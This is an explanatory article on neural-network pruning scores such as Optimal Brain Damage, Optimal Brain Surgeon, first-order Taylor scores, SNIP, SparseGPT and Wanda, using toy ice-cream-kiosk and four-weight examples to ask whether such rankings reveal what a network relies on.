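# Whether pruning scores show which weights and units a neural network relies on

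## What does it mean for a network to rely on a weight?

Pruning removes parts of a trained neural network, usually to make it smaller and reduce the computation it needs. Researchers have pruned networks since the late 1980s. Most of their methods give each part a pruning score, an estimate of how much it matters, and remove the lowest-scoring parts first. Whether the resulting ranking also shows what the network relies on to produce an answer depends on the evidence and on what "relies on" means, because people who build and study networks use the phrase for at least three different things.

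### Networks, loss and curvature

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (Vadera and Ameen, 2021) describes the usual layout, in which neurons are arranged in layers and weighted links connect each neuron to neurons in the previous layer. A neuron multiplies each incoming signal by the weight on its link, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The result, called the neuron's activation, goes to the next layer. In image networks, a small grid of weights slides across the picture and produces a channel, which is a map of where some pattern occurs. In language models, attention heads carry information from one word's position to another's. Here, "unit" means a neuron, a channel or an attention head.

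The number of weights in neural networks grew quickly. LeNet-5, an early network for reading handwritten digits, had about 60,000. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, had over 60 million, and VGG16, a later entrant, had over 138 million.

Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures the network's error on a set of examples. The gradient determines the direction of each step, and the learning rate sets its size. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes when that weight moves slightly and the others stay fixed. When training has gone well, the gradient is close to zero, so a small change to any one weight would not lower the loss much.

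Curvature is how fast the slope of the loss changes as a weight moves. At a minimum of the loss, a weight with low curvature can move further than one with high curvature before the loss rises noticeably. The Hessian is a table with an entry for each weight's curvature and an entry for each pair of weights, which records how moving one changes the slope along the other.

### The pruning loop

*Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1990) describes a pruning procedure that has changed little since. It trains the network to a reasonable solution, scores every weight, deletes some of the lowest-scoring weights, then resumes training and repeats. Deleting a weight means setting it to zero and keeping it there. *Formal Algorithms for Model Efficiency* (2025) gives nearly the same steps for both weights and larger structures, but makes retraining optional.

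In *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020) represent the mask, which records which weights survive, as a list of ones and zeros with one entry per weight. Multiplying the weights by the mask gives the pruned network. Sparsity is the fraction of weights removed. Engineers can reach the desired sparsity in one step or in several rounds with retraining in between, and gradual pruning can usually remove more weights for the same accuracy. Renda and colleagues removed a fifth of the remaining weights in each round. After eight rounds, about a sixth of the original weights remained, and their pruned ResNet-50, a standard image network, still matched the accuracy of the full network.

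A pruned network can be retrained by fine-tuning or by rewinding. Fine-tuning keeps the surviving weights at their final values and trains them a little longer, typically at the small learning rate used at the end of the original training. Rewinding resets the surviving weights to their values at or near the start of training, then trains them again on the original schedule. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin devised rewinding to test the "lottery ticket hypothesis", the proposal that a large network contains a small subnetwork that could have learned the task just as well by itself.

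Engineers also choose whether to remove individual weights or whole units. Removing individual weights leaves scattered gaps, which don't speed up the network on ordinary hardware until a large fraction of the weights is gone. Removing whole units leaves a smaller dense network, which can run faster straight away.

### Removal effect, necessity and function

In the simplest sense, a network relies on a weight or unit if it does worse without that part and with everything else unchanged. Researchers measure this removal effect by ablation, which means deleting the part and comparing the network's performance before and after. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, define the effect for a unit as the error with the unit removed minus the error with it in place.

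Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, measured the effect of removing each of the 20 units in the first layer of a small digit-recognition network with an accuracy of 94.6%. Removing the most important unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, and removing one of the least important lowered it by 1.4. Removing a third unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but made the network better at recognising fives. The effect of removing a part therefore depends on the examples used to measure it as well as on the part, and can even change sign from one set of examples to another.

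Necessity is a stronger claim. A part is necessary if no network made of the remaining parts could do as well, even after retraining. If a network recovers after a part is removed, the part was not necessary. Failure to recover doesn't prove the opposite, because nobody can try every setting of the remaining weights and the retraining may have been poor. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) found that they could delete about half of AlexNet's connections without retraining or losing accuracy. With retraining, they could cut its weights from 61 million to 6.7 million. The additional connections they deleted had a removal effect as a group, but the network could do without them after retraining. Meyes and colleagues saw something similar in VGG-19, a larger image network. They deleted a quarter of the channels in one of its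 two most important layers, and a single pass through the training data brought top-five accuracy (how often the correct answer is among the network's five best guesses) back to within a percentage point of the original.

In the remaining sense, function, a part matters because it carries out an identifiable step of the computation, such as detecting an edge in a picture or an upward count in a list of numbers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) starts from the view that a network's weights implement an algorithm and that different parts learn different steps of it. On this account, mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer networks, aims to describe what each part does.

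### Two units with one signal

A made-up network shows how the three can differ. It predicts how many ice creams a kiosk will sell from the weather forecast, and its loss is the squared error. One of its units outputs how many degrees the temperature is above 15, so on a 25-degree day its activation is 10. Its outgoing weight is 4, so it adds 40 sales to the prediction, which is exactly right. Deleting the unit makes the prediction 40 too low, and the loss for that day rises from 0 to 1,600. If no other unit receives the temperature, this one is also necessary, and its function is clear.

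Now suppose we copy the unit, keeping the same incoming weights, and halve the outgoing weight of both units. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) used this operation to widen networks without changing what they compute. The kiosk's predictions stay the same on every possible day, but each unit now contributes 20 sales, so deleting one raises the loss to 400, a quarter of what it was when we deleted the single unit.

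Neither copy is necessary any longer. Srinivas and Babu (2015) worked out the general case in *Data-free parameter pruning for Deep Neural Networks*. If two units have identical incoming weights, an engineer can remove one and add its outgoing weight to the other's without changing the output. In the kiosk network, the remaining copy's outgoing weight goes from 2 back to 4. In a small network that sorted spam from ordinary email, Srinivas and Babu's method kept the test error low as they removed units, but it broke down completely without the weight adjustment.

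Both copies serve the same function as the original. An explanation of the kiosk's predictions would have to include the warmth signal, which both units carry. So each copy has a clear function and a modest removal effect, but neither is necessary. Scores that do not involve removal have the same problem. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) describes two neurons that both rank as highly important by the information they carry about the right answer, although either could replace the other once the outgoing weights change.

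Removing a unit can also have no effect on the prediction, even when the network uses that unit. Suppose the kiosk stocks only 40 ice creams, the network caps its prediction at 40, and both copies have the full outgoing weight of 4. On the day of 25 degrees the copies add up to 80, which the cap reduces to 40, so deleting either copy changes nothing, while deleting both removes the whole 40. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares such cases to an old example from the philosophy of causation, in which two people throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one throw at a time would show no cause. Testing on more varied examples helps. On a day of 17 degrees the two copies add up to 16, which is below the cap, and deleting one halves the prediction.

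It is less clear how often this happens in real networks. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes redundancy as ubiquitous in biological and artificial neural networks. Mueller (2024) was more careful. He knew of no confirmed case in a large language model where several parts were all active and each was sufficient. He thought that parts with the same effect would mostly add up, so removing any one of them would have some effect, as in the kiosk with the halved weights. He did consider a related pattern established, in which a second part takes over only after the first is removed.

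Meyes and colleagues looked for redundancy in their digit network by deleting units in pairs. For some pairs, the damage exceeded the sum of the damage from the two single deletions. For one pair, the network misclassified more than half of the images of the digit six only when both units were missing. They took this as a sign that the units held overlapping information. The result suggests overlap, but two units with quite different signals can produce the same excess if deleting either one alone leaves just enough evidence for the right answer.

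A part may also do a recognisable job but have little direct influence on the output. Mueller gives the example of Pythia 70M, a small language model that can continue a numbered list. Earlier work had traced this behaviour to a component that promotes the next item in a sequence. Nothing appeared to feed into that component, because the method kept only components with a sizeable effect on the final answer. When Mueller looked for influences on the component itself, he found a chain of simpler detectors, first for particular numbers, then for runs of numbers, then for runs that increase.

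The opposite mismatch is also easy to construct. If a unit in the kiosk network outputs the same value every day and so adds 30 sales to every prediction, deleting it lowers every prediction by 30 sales. Yet the unit's output doesn't depend on the forecast, and a constant term elsewhere could replace it. For this reason, interpretability researchers often replace an activation with its average over many inputs, which would change nothing here, whereas pruning sets it to zero.

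### What each field needs

Pruning scores estimate the effect of removing a weight or unit. Le Cun and colleagues define a weight's score as the change in the loss that deleting it would cause. They note that deleting each weight in turn and measuring the loss again would take far too long, so they predict the change from the curvature of the loss. Other methods use the gradient. Earlier, *Skeletonization* (Mozer and Smolensky, 1988) proposed a measure of "relevance" to identify the units most critical to performance, so that the least relevant could be removed.

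People who compress networks care about necessity, meaning whether a network can regain its accuracy without a given weight or unit. Renda and colleagues state the goal of pruning as greater efficiency at the same accuracy, and retraining is a normal part of the procedure. An engineer who deletes a unit, sees the accuracy collapse and recovers it by fine-tuning has lost only some computing time. That engineer can use a score based on the removal effect to predict what will be easy to replace, though the prediction may be good or bad.

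Interpretability researchers want to know a part's function, though they often look for it by removing the part. Mueller accepts that finding the components with a direct effect on the output may be enough for someone who only wants to prune or edit a model, but argues that explaining how the model reaches its answer requires the intermediate steps too. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) cautions that when altering a set of components changes the behaviour, researchers often present that set as "the" mechanism, even though other routes through the network may be equally capable of producing the behaviour. The paper calls a part necessary if, on a given input, the output would have been different without it. This sense of "necessity" is narrower than the one in the compression question. It is closer to a removal effect, since it leaves out retraining.

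Attribution maps are easy to confuse with pruning scores, partly because the literature uses the word "saliency" for both. An attribution map shows how much each part of an input contributed to an output. For a photograph that a network labels "dog", it might highlight the pixels around the ears. Meyes and colleagues mention Grad-CAM, a widely used technique of this sort, and distinguish it from their own work on the network's inner parts. An attribution map scores the input, usually one input at a time, while a pruning score applies to a weight or unit and usually summarises many examples. Copying the kiosk's warmth unit cut the effect of removing the original to a quarter, but a map that uses only the gradient of the prediction with respect to the forecast would not change, because the network still computes the same function of the weather.

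## How do Optimal Brain Damage and Taylor scores rank weights and units?

Deleting a weight sets it to zero. The slope and curvature of the loss at the weight's current value can be used to predict how the deletion will change the loss, without running the network again. The common pruning scores are predictions of this kind. They differ in which terms of the prediction they keep, whether they let the other weights adjust, and whether they use the error of the whole network or of one layer as the loss.

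### The loss as a Taylor series

A Taylor series approximates a function near a point by adding a term for its slope, a term for its curvature and further terms that are small when the move is small. Suppose a network has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and we change them by δ₁ and δ₂. Up to the curvature terms, the loss changes by

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + ½h₁δ₁² + ½h₂δ₂² + kδ₁δ₂

Here g₁ and g₂ are the gradients, h₁ and h₂ are the curvatures, and k is the cross term, the Hessian's entry for the pair of weights. A larger network has a gradient term and a curvature term for every weight and a cross term for every pair.

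Deleting w₁ alone means setting δ₁ to −w₁ and δ₂ to zero, which leaves

−g₁w₁ + ½h₁w₁²

*A Taxonomy of Channel Pruning Signals in CNNs* (Persand, Anderson and Gregg, 2019) sorts the scores for image networks partly by which terms of this expression they keep. Optimal Brain Damage (OBD) keeps the curvature term and drops the gradient term, while first-order methods do the reverse.

A made-up network has four weights, a = 1, b = 1, c = 1.4 and d = 0.5. Training has reached a minimum, so all the gradients are zero. The curvatures are 4, 4, 1 and 20, in the same order. The cross term between a and b is 3.8, and the others are zero. For simplicity, the loss is quadratic, so the formula gives the exact increase in loss from any deletion.

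An engineer pruning by magnitude would delete d, the smallest weight. That raises the loss by ½ × 20 × 0.5² = 2.5, more than deleting any other single weight would, because the loss rises steeply on either side of d's current value.

### Optimal Brain Damage

Le Cun and colleagues wanted a score that did not equate a weight's size with its importance. They could not compute the full Taylor expansion, because even their 1990 digit-recognition network, with about 2,600 adjustable weights, had a Hessian with about 6.5 million entries. They simplified the expansion with three approximations.

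The diagonal approximation drops the cross terms, so the change in loss from deleting several weights is the sum of the changes from deleting each one. The extremal approximation assumes that training has converged to a minimum, where the gradients are zero. Curvatures can't be negative at a minimum, so under this assumption no deletion can lower the loss. The quadratic approximation drops all terms above second order. The OBD score for a weight w with curvature h is the remaining term, hw²/2.

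In the four-weight network, a and b each score 2, c scores 0.98 and d scores 2.5. OBD therefore prunes c, the largest of the four weights, which raises the loss by 0.98.

The diagonal approximation underestimates the rise in loss when an engineer deletes a and b together. Their scores add up to 4, but the cross term adds another 3.8 × 1 × 1, so the loss rises by 7.8. Since the OBD procedure deletes a batch of low-scoring weights before it computes new scores, this kind of error can occur in any round.

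OBD also needs the curvatures, which Le Cun and colleagues compute with a backward pass much like the one that computes gradients. The curvature for the weight from unit j to unit i is the square of unit j's output multiplied by the curvature of the loss with respect to unit i's total input. At the output layer, this input curvature follows directly from the error formula. For any earlier unit, they multiply the input curvature of each unit it feeds by the square of the connecting weight, add up the products, and multiply the total by the squared slope of the unit's activation function. They then add a correction for that function's own curvature. Leaving out the correction saves computation and guarantees that no estimate is negative. They average the results over the training examples. Where several connections share one weight, as in image networks, they add up the curvatures of those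 connections. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as the gradient.

The backward pass uses the diagonal approximation, because it adds up squares and leaves out interactions between the units downstream. If a unit feeds two others whose effects on the output cancel exactly, the true curvature with respect to the first unit's activation is zero, but the backward pass gives a positive number.

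The OBD score is exact for single deletions in the last layer of the ice-cream kiosk network. On a 25-degree day, the warmth unit's activation is 10 and its outgoing weight is 4. The curvature of the squared error with respect to the prediction is 2, so the weight's curvature is 2 × 10² = 200. Its OBD score is ½ × 200 × 4² = 1,600, which matches the measured increase in error when we delete the unit. If we split the unit into two copies with outgoing weights of 2, each copy scores 400, which also matches the measured increase. The two scores add up to 800, but deleting both copies raises the error by 1,600.

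In the OBD recipe, the engineer chooses an architecture, trains the network, computes the curvatures and then the scores, deletes some of the lowest-scoring weights, and goes back to training. Le Cun and colleagues also mention gentler variants, in which the engineer shrinks the low-scoring weights instead of deleting them, or lets deleted weights grow back during later training.

### Optimal Brain Surgeon

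In *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992), Hassibi and Stork objected to the diagonal approximation because every Hessian they had examined had large off-diagonal terms. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon (OBS), keeps the other two approximations but uses the whole Hessian and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted one.

For each weight wᵢ, they look for the set of changes to all the weights that raises the loss least, on condition that wᵢ ends at zero. They then delete the weight for which this least rise is smallest. In symbols, they minimise ½δᵀHδ, where δ lists the changes to all the weights and H is the Hessian, subject to δᵢ = −wᵢ. The standard technique adds the condition to the formula with a multiplier λ and sets the derivative to zero. This gives Hδ + λeᵢ = 0, where eᵢ is a list with a one in position i and zeros elsewhere. Solving for δ requires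 the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, and the condition δᵢ = −wᵢ then fixes λ at wᵢ/[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ, where [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ is the inverse's diagonal entry for the weight. Substituting this back gives the correction and the score:

δ = −(wᵢ/[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ) × column i of H⁻¹

rise in loss = wᵢ²/(2[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ)

If the Hessian has no cross terms, [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ is 1/hᵢ and the OBS score becomes the OBD score. If all the curvatures hᵢ are also equal, the ranking is by magnitude. Hassibi and Stork therefore present OBD and magnitude pruning as special cases of OBS.

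In the four-weight network, the inverse's diagonal entry for a is 4/(4² − 3.8²), or about 2.56, so a's score is 1/(2 × 2.56) = 0.195. By symmetry, b scores the same. Neither c nor d interacts with another weight, so their scores don't change.

| Weight | Value | Curvature | OBD score (others fixed) | OBS score (others adjusted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.195 |
| b | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.195 |
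| c | 1.4 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| d | 0.5 | 20 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

OBS deletes a or b. If it deletes a, the correction raises b from 1 to 1.95, and the loss rises by only 0.195. The two weights do almost the same job, so one can take over from the other, as one copy of the kiosk's warmth unit could. The low score depends on the correction. If a is deleted and b stays at 1, the loss rises by 2, about twice as much as it does with OBD's choice.

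Deleting one of the pair also changes the ranking. With a gone and b at 1.95, b's score is ½ × 4 × 1.95² = 7.6, so b moves from joint lowest to highest. An engineer who deleted both weights because of their initial scores would expect the loss to rise by 0.39, but it would rise by 7.8. The OBS procedure avoids this by deleting one weight at a time. It computes the inverse Hessian and finds the weight with the lowest score. If the predicted rise in error is much smaller than the current error, it deletes that weight, adjusts the others and computes the inverse again. Otherwise it stops, and the engineer may retrain. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) poses the same problem for a whole group of weights, which are all set to zero at once while the remaining weights adjust to limit the rise in loss. If the group is a and b, no remaining weights can compensate, and the loss rises by 7.8.

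The OBD score estimates the effect of removing a weight. The OBS score estimates how much of the damage would remain after a quick repair to the other weights, which is closer to measuring how necessary the weight is. A weight like a can have a sizeable removal effect and still be almost unnecessary, so the two scores can differ for it and both be correct. But the repair in OBS covers only adjustments that the local curvature predicts. Full retraining can move the weights much further, to solutions that the Hessian at the old minimum gives no information about.

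Inverting the Hessian is the hard part. Hassibi and Stork show that, when the network's outputs are close to their targets, the Hessian is approximately the average over training examples of the products of the output's gradients with respect to each pair of weights. They can therefore start with a simple matrix that has a small constant on its diagonal and add one example at a time, updating the inverse directly with a standard formula. The constant acts as a penalty on large changes to the weights. Without it, the two kiosk copies would make the Hessian impossible to invert, because raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. With it, each copy's score is close to zero.

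### Gates and the first-order score

The oldest of these scores uses only the gradient term, which the second-order methods drop. Mozer and Smolensky imagined a gate on each unit, a number α that multiplies the unit's activation before it reaches the next layer. At α = 1 the unit works normally, and at α = 0 it has no influence. They called the effect of removing a unit its relevance, defined as the error at α = 0 minus the error at α = 1. They approximated this with −∂E/∂α at α = 1, which would be exact if the error were linear in α.

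The gate never has to exist in the program. Write z for the unit's activation, so that the next layer receives αz. By the chain rule, the derivative of the error with respect to α is z times the derivative with respect to the signal the next layer receives. At α = 1, that signal is the activation itself, so

∂E/∂α = z × ∂E/∂z

The gate derivative is the activation times its gradient. Almost thirty years later, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues derived the same quantity from the Taylor series in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016). They expanded the loss around the current activation z, set z to zero and dropped the curvature term, partly because it takes a lot of computation. They expected this term to be small in networks with ReLU activations, which output the input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a channel, which has an activation at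 every position in the image, they average the product over the positions, take the absolute value and then average over examples. The absolute value is the main change from skeletonization.

### Why the signed term vanishes

Slightly changing a unit's gate has the same effect as scaling all of its outgoing weights by the same factor. At a minimum of the loss, no small change to the weights alters the average loss to first order. So activation times gradient, averaged over the training examples, is zero for every unit, even one whose deletion would ruin the network. The average of weight times gradient is also zero for every weight, which is why Le Cun and colleagues could drop the first-order term.

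The average is zero because positive and negative values from individual examples cancel. Suppose the kiosk has records of two 25-degree days, with 38 ice creams sold on one and 42 on the other. The network predicts 40 for both, which gives the lowest possible average squared error. On the day with 38 sales, a lower prediction would reduce the loss, and the warmth unit's activation times gradient is 160. On the day with 42 sales, it is −160. These values average to 0, but their absolute values average to 160.

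Deleting the unit raises the loss by 1,440 on one day and 1,760 on the other, an average of 1,600. Both versions of the first-order score fall far short of this because they leave out the curvature term, which adds 1,600 on each day. The gradient term accounts for a change of only 160, up or down. If the two days had brought 36 and 44 sales, the absolute score would have doubled to 320, while the average removal effect would have stayed at 1,600. If both had brought 40, the score would have been zero. The absolute score therefore depends on the network's remaining error as well as on the unit's contribution.

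The score can still rank units, because all the units share the same errors. A copy of the warmth unit with half the outgoing weight scores 80, half as much as the original. Molchanov and colleagues justify the score by pointing out that the product still varies across examples when its average is zero. If the products follow a normal distribution centred on zero, their average absolute value is about 0.8 times the standard deviation.

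Mozer and Smolensky dealt with the same difficulty differently. They trained their networks on squared error but found that it made the relevance estimates far too low as the output approached its target. They therefore computed relevance from the output's absolute error, whose slope stays the same however small the error gets. This suits networks like theirs, whose targets lie at the extremes of the output's range, because the output can never overshoot its target and the slope always has the right sign. The kiosk network can predict slightly too many sales, and absolute error would then give its warmth unit a large negative relevance.

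Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. At a minimum of the loss plus this penalty, the gradient of the loss is not zero but g = −λw, where λ sets the penalty's strength. The first-order estimate of how much deleting a weight increases the loss, −gw, then equals λw², so ranking weights by this signed term is the same as ranking them by magnitude.

### Squares, groups and batches

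In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) replaced the absolute value with a square. They define a weight's importance as the squared change in the loss when it is deleted, and their first-order estimate of this is (gw)². They also derive a version that includes curvature. They argue that deleting some units lowers the loss, because training on small batches of examples leaves a network near a minimum but rarely at one. Squaring gives the same score to a deletion that lowers the loss and one that raises it by the same amount. Persand and colleagues note that the engineer is therefore now looking for the parts whose deletion changes the loss least in either direction.

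Most classifiers are trained with a negative log-likelihood loss, which measures how improbable the right answers are according to the network. If such a network's probabilities match the data, the average squared gradient at the minimum, called the Fisher information, equals the curvature h. The average of (gw)² over single examples is then hw², twice the OBD score, so the two methods rank weights identically. *Less is MoE* (2026), a paper on pruning language models that send each input through a few of many subnetworks, adds that the rankings differ when the network is away from the minimum or the data are unlike the training data.

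In the kiosk example, the match holds only when the errors have the variance assumed in the loss. For an assumed variance of 4, the loss is the squared error divided by 8, and the warmth unit's removal effect is 200. When sales are 38 and 42, the errors have that variance, and the average squared first-order term is 400, twice the removal effect. When sales are 39 and 41, the term falls to 100, but the removal effect is still 200.

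The 2019 method can score a unit from its individual weights in two ways. It can add the products gw and square the total, or square each product and add the squares. Adding first gives the same score as putting a gate on the unit, because the gate's derivative equals the sum of the products. But positive and negative products can cancel, and Molchanov and colleagues found that adding first tracked the true importance poorly when the group of weights was very large. They therefore add the squares unless they use gates.

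The order of averaging matters for the same reason. The 2019 method averages the gradient over a batch before squaring it. The score is zero when both kiosk days are in one batch, because their gradients cancel, but not when each day has its own batch. In practice the method averages scores over many batches, smooths them over pruning rounds and removes about 2% of the original channels at a time.

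Raw activation-times-gradient scores vary in size with a layer's depth, so to compare units in different layers, the 2016 method divides each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer. The 2019 method skips this step because its score is expressed as a squared change in the loss in every layer. Persand and colleagues varied the quantity scored, the formula, the way of combining values and the scaling separately, which produced 396 different scores. A network's "Taylor ranking" therefore depends on several choices, each of which can change the order.

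First-order scores are still a standard starting point for pruning language models. In *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) start with the squared product of each weight and its gradient. Gradients for all the weights in a large model take too much memory, so they estimate the gradients from a pair of much smaller matrices trained alongside the frozen weights. They also track how much each attention head or neuron moves in the ranking between estimates, because randomness in training can reorder the lowest-scoring heads and neurons but hardly affects the order of the highest-scoring ones.

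### Scoring connections before training

In *SNIP*, Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) applied the gate idea to individual connections in an untrained network. They multiply each connection's weight by a variable c, which is 1 when the connection is present and 0 when it is absent. They then take the derivative of the loss with respect to each c at c = 1. A single backward pass gives this derivative for every connection, so they don't have to delete connections one by one. Each connection's score is the absolute value of its derivative divided by the sum of the absolute values over all connections, which doesn't affect the order. They keep the highest-scoring connections, delete the rest and train the remaining network normally. In their experiments, one batch of about 100 examples was enough to compute the scores.

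Lee and colleagues introduced c to measure a connection's importance independently of its weight. But by the chain rule, their score is the absolute value of the weight times its gradient, as *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) shows. This is the first-order Taylor score, computed at random starting weights. The gradient term doesn't vanish there because the network is far from a minimum. Lee and colleagues prefer the absolute value to the signed term of skeletonization because a connection with a strong effect of either sign is worth keeping so that training can change its weight. Their score therefore indicates which connections strongly affect the loss at the start of training. It can't show what the network relies on, since the network hasn't learned anything yet, though one might hope that training goes on to use the connections the score picks out.

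### One layer's output in place of the loss

Gradients and curvatures of the full loss take a lot of computation for language models with billions of weights. Two widely used methods avoid computing them by pruning each layer separately, so that its output changes as little as possible.

In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) apply OBS to this smaller problem. They run sample text through the model and record the inputs X to a layer. Each row of the layer's weight matrix holds the incoming weights of one output. For each row, they look for a sparse replacement that reproduces the original output on X with the smallest squared error. This error is quadratic in the weights, so the OBS formulas are exact for a single deletion. Its Hessian depends only on X, so every row in the layer starts with the same Hessian.

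The rows lose different weights, however, and would soon need different inverses. Frantar and Alistarh avoid this by going through the columns in a fixed order and adjusting only the weights to the right of each one they delete. When they reach each block of 128 columns, they use the current OBS scores to choose which of its weights to delete. This let them prune models with about 175 billion weights in under four and a half hours on one graphics processor. They describe the method as entirely local because it uses no gradient of the full model's loss.

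*OBS-Diff* (2025) uses the same local formula for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) adapts it to recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in. That version makes all its adjustments in one pass without recomputing the Hessian after each one. This saves time but omits the update that captured the change in b's score.

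Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, dropped both the inverse and the adjustment. Their method, Wanda, scores the weight from input j to output i as

|Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared values of input j over all the words in the sample. Language models have a few input features about 100 times larger than the rest, and a small weight on one of those can matter more than a large weight elsewhere. If a weight of 0.2 has an input of size 100 and a weight of 3 has an input of size 1, magnitude pruning removes the 0.2 and Wanda removes the 3.

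Wanda's score is the square root of the OBD score for the squared error in a layer's output. Deleting Wᵢⱼ changes output i by Wᵢⱼ times input j at each word, so the squared error summed over words is Wᵢⱼ²‖Xⱼ‖². The curvature of this error along the weight is 2‖Xⱼ‖², so the OBD formula, half the curvature times the weight squared, gives the same expression. Taking the square root doesn't change the ranking. Sun and colleagues also show that SparseGPT's score reduces to the square of Wanda's once they remove the damping constant and the cross terms. They compare Wanda's relation to SparseGPT with OBD's relation to OBS.

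Both methods therefore estimate the damage to one layer's output, which may or may not change the network's prediction. In the capped version of the kiosk network, deleting either warmth unit's outgoing weight leaves the prediction, and so the loss, unchanged on a 25-degree day. Wanda still scores that weight at 4 × 10 = 40, because deleting it lowers the sum before the cap by 40.

Wanda also compares weights only within a row. To prune a layer by half, it removes half the incoming weights of every output, regardless of how much the model uses that output. Sun and colleagues found that this worked better for language models than ranking a whole layer together, but they saw no such advantage for image classifiers. The resulting ranking shows which inputs contribute most to a neuron's sum, but it gives no basis for comparing that neuron with another.

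### Rescaling a unit

Magnitude and the Taylor scores also differ in networks with ReLU units. If we multiply all of a ReLU unit's incoming weights and its bias (a constant it adds to its input) by a positive number s, its activation becomes s times larger. Dividing its outgoing weights by s cancels the change, so the network's output stays the same for every input. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) formally defines this rescaling.

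Rescaling a unit does change the magnitudes of its weights. If we multiply the incoming weights of the kiosk's warmth unit by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, its activation on the 25-degree day becomes 100 and its outgoing weight falls from 4 to 0.4. In the four-weight network, suppose d is an incoming weight of a ReLU unit and the other three weights are not connected to that unit. Rescaling the unit by 4 turns d from the smallest weight into the largest, so pruning by magnitude would now delete a or b instead. Rescaling each unit by a different factor can drastically reorder a magnitude ranking without changing what the network does. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) makes the same point about ranking units by the variance of their activations. Rescaling no longer affects this ranking if each unit's variance is multiplied by the sum of its squared outgoing weights.

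Rescaling leaves every removal effect unchanged, and the Taylor scores, which estimate removal effects, don't change either. When a weight becomes s times larger, a given change in it has 1/s as much effect, so its gradient falls to g/s and its curvature to h/s². The products are the same as before:

(sw) × (g/s) = wg

(h/s²) × (sw)² = hw²

After rescaling, d is 2 and its curvature is 1.25, so its OBD score is still 2.5. The kiosk's outgoing weight now has a curvature of 20,000, and ½ × 20,000 × 0.4² is still 1,600. The OBS score is also unchanged if the Hessian has no added constant, because the inverse's diagonal entry and the squared weight both grow by s². Wanda's scores for a rescaled unit's incoming weights all grow by the same factor, so their order within the row stays the same, but a ranking across the whole layer could change.

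Since the loss doesn't change as s varies, its derivative with respect to s is zero. At s = 1, this means that the sum of weight times gradient over a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias equals the sum over its outgoing weights. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020) proves this law for a wide class of gradient-based scores, at any point in training, along with a similar law for the whole network. As a result, a layer with few weights tends to have high average scores, because it divides the same total among fewer weights. A weight can therefore rank high in a network-wide list partly because its layer has few weights.

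In practice, weight decay makes magnitude less arbitrary than the rescaling argument might suggest. It favours the rescaled version of a network with the smallest sum of squared weights, so training tends to settle each unit's scale. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) proposes a score that, like magnitude, needs no data, but is based on the paths that run through each weight, so rescaling doesn't change it. On an image network, pruning by this score matched the accuracy of magnitude pruning.

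## Why might a pruning ranking show how a network works?

Pruning scores estimate the effect of removing weights or units from a network. To use the ranking to explain how the network works, we also have to infer that the network computes with the parts whose removal would greatly hurt its performance.

A network's output depends only on its input, its weights and the way they connect. So, the argument goes, if an engineer can delete most of the parts and the output hardly changes, whatever produces the output must be in the parts that remain. The ranking picks out those parts, and if there are few enough, a person can work out what they do. The people who first made this argument tested it mostly on tiny tasks whose answers they already knew.

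### Relevance and rules

Mozer and Smolensky complained in 1988 that anyone who looked inside a neural network would see only "a big pile of goo". They wanted relevance scores both to speed up learning and to describe a network by a small number of rules. For describing a network, they thought one might prefer a simple network that is right in 95% of cases to a complicated one that is always right.

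They also explained why the weights alone are not enough to judge a unit's influence. A unit with large outgoing weights can have little influence if its effects cancel out, if the units it feeds are already near the limit of their range, or if those units have small outgoing weights themselves. It can also have little influence if its activation barely varies, as with the kiosk unit that outputs the same value every day.

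Their first test, the cue salience problem, used a network with four inputs, one hidden unit (a unit between the inputs and the output) and one output. Input A always matched the right answer, and the other three matched it less well or not at all. The table gives averages over 100 trained networks.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the right answer | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
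| Weight to the hidden unit | 3.15 | 1.23 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| Estimated relevance | 0.46 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

The weights followed the correlations in the training data, but the relevance scores were much higher for A, the one input that is enough to solve the problem, than for the other inputs. Removing A raised the error by 5.36, while removing any other input made almost no difference. The estimated effect of removing A was less than a tenth of the true effect, but the estimates still ranked A clearly first.

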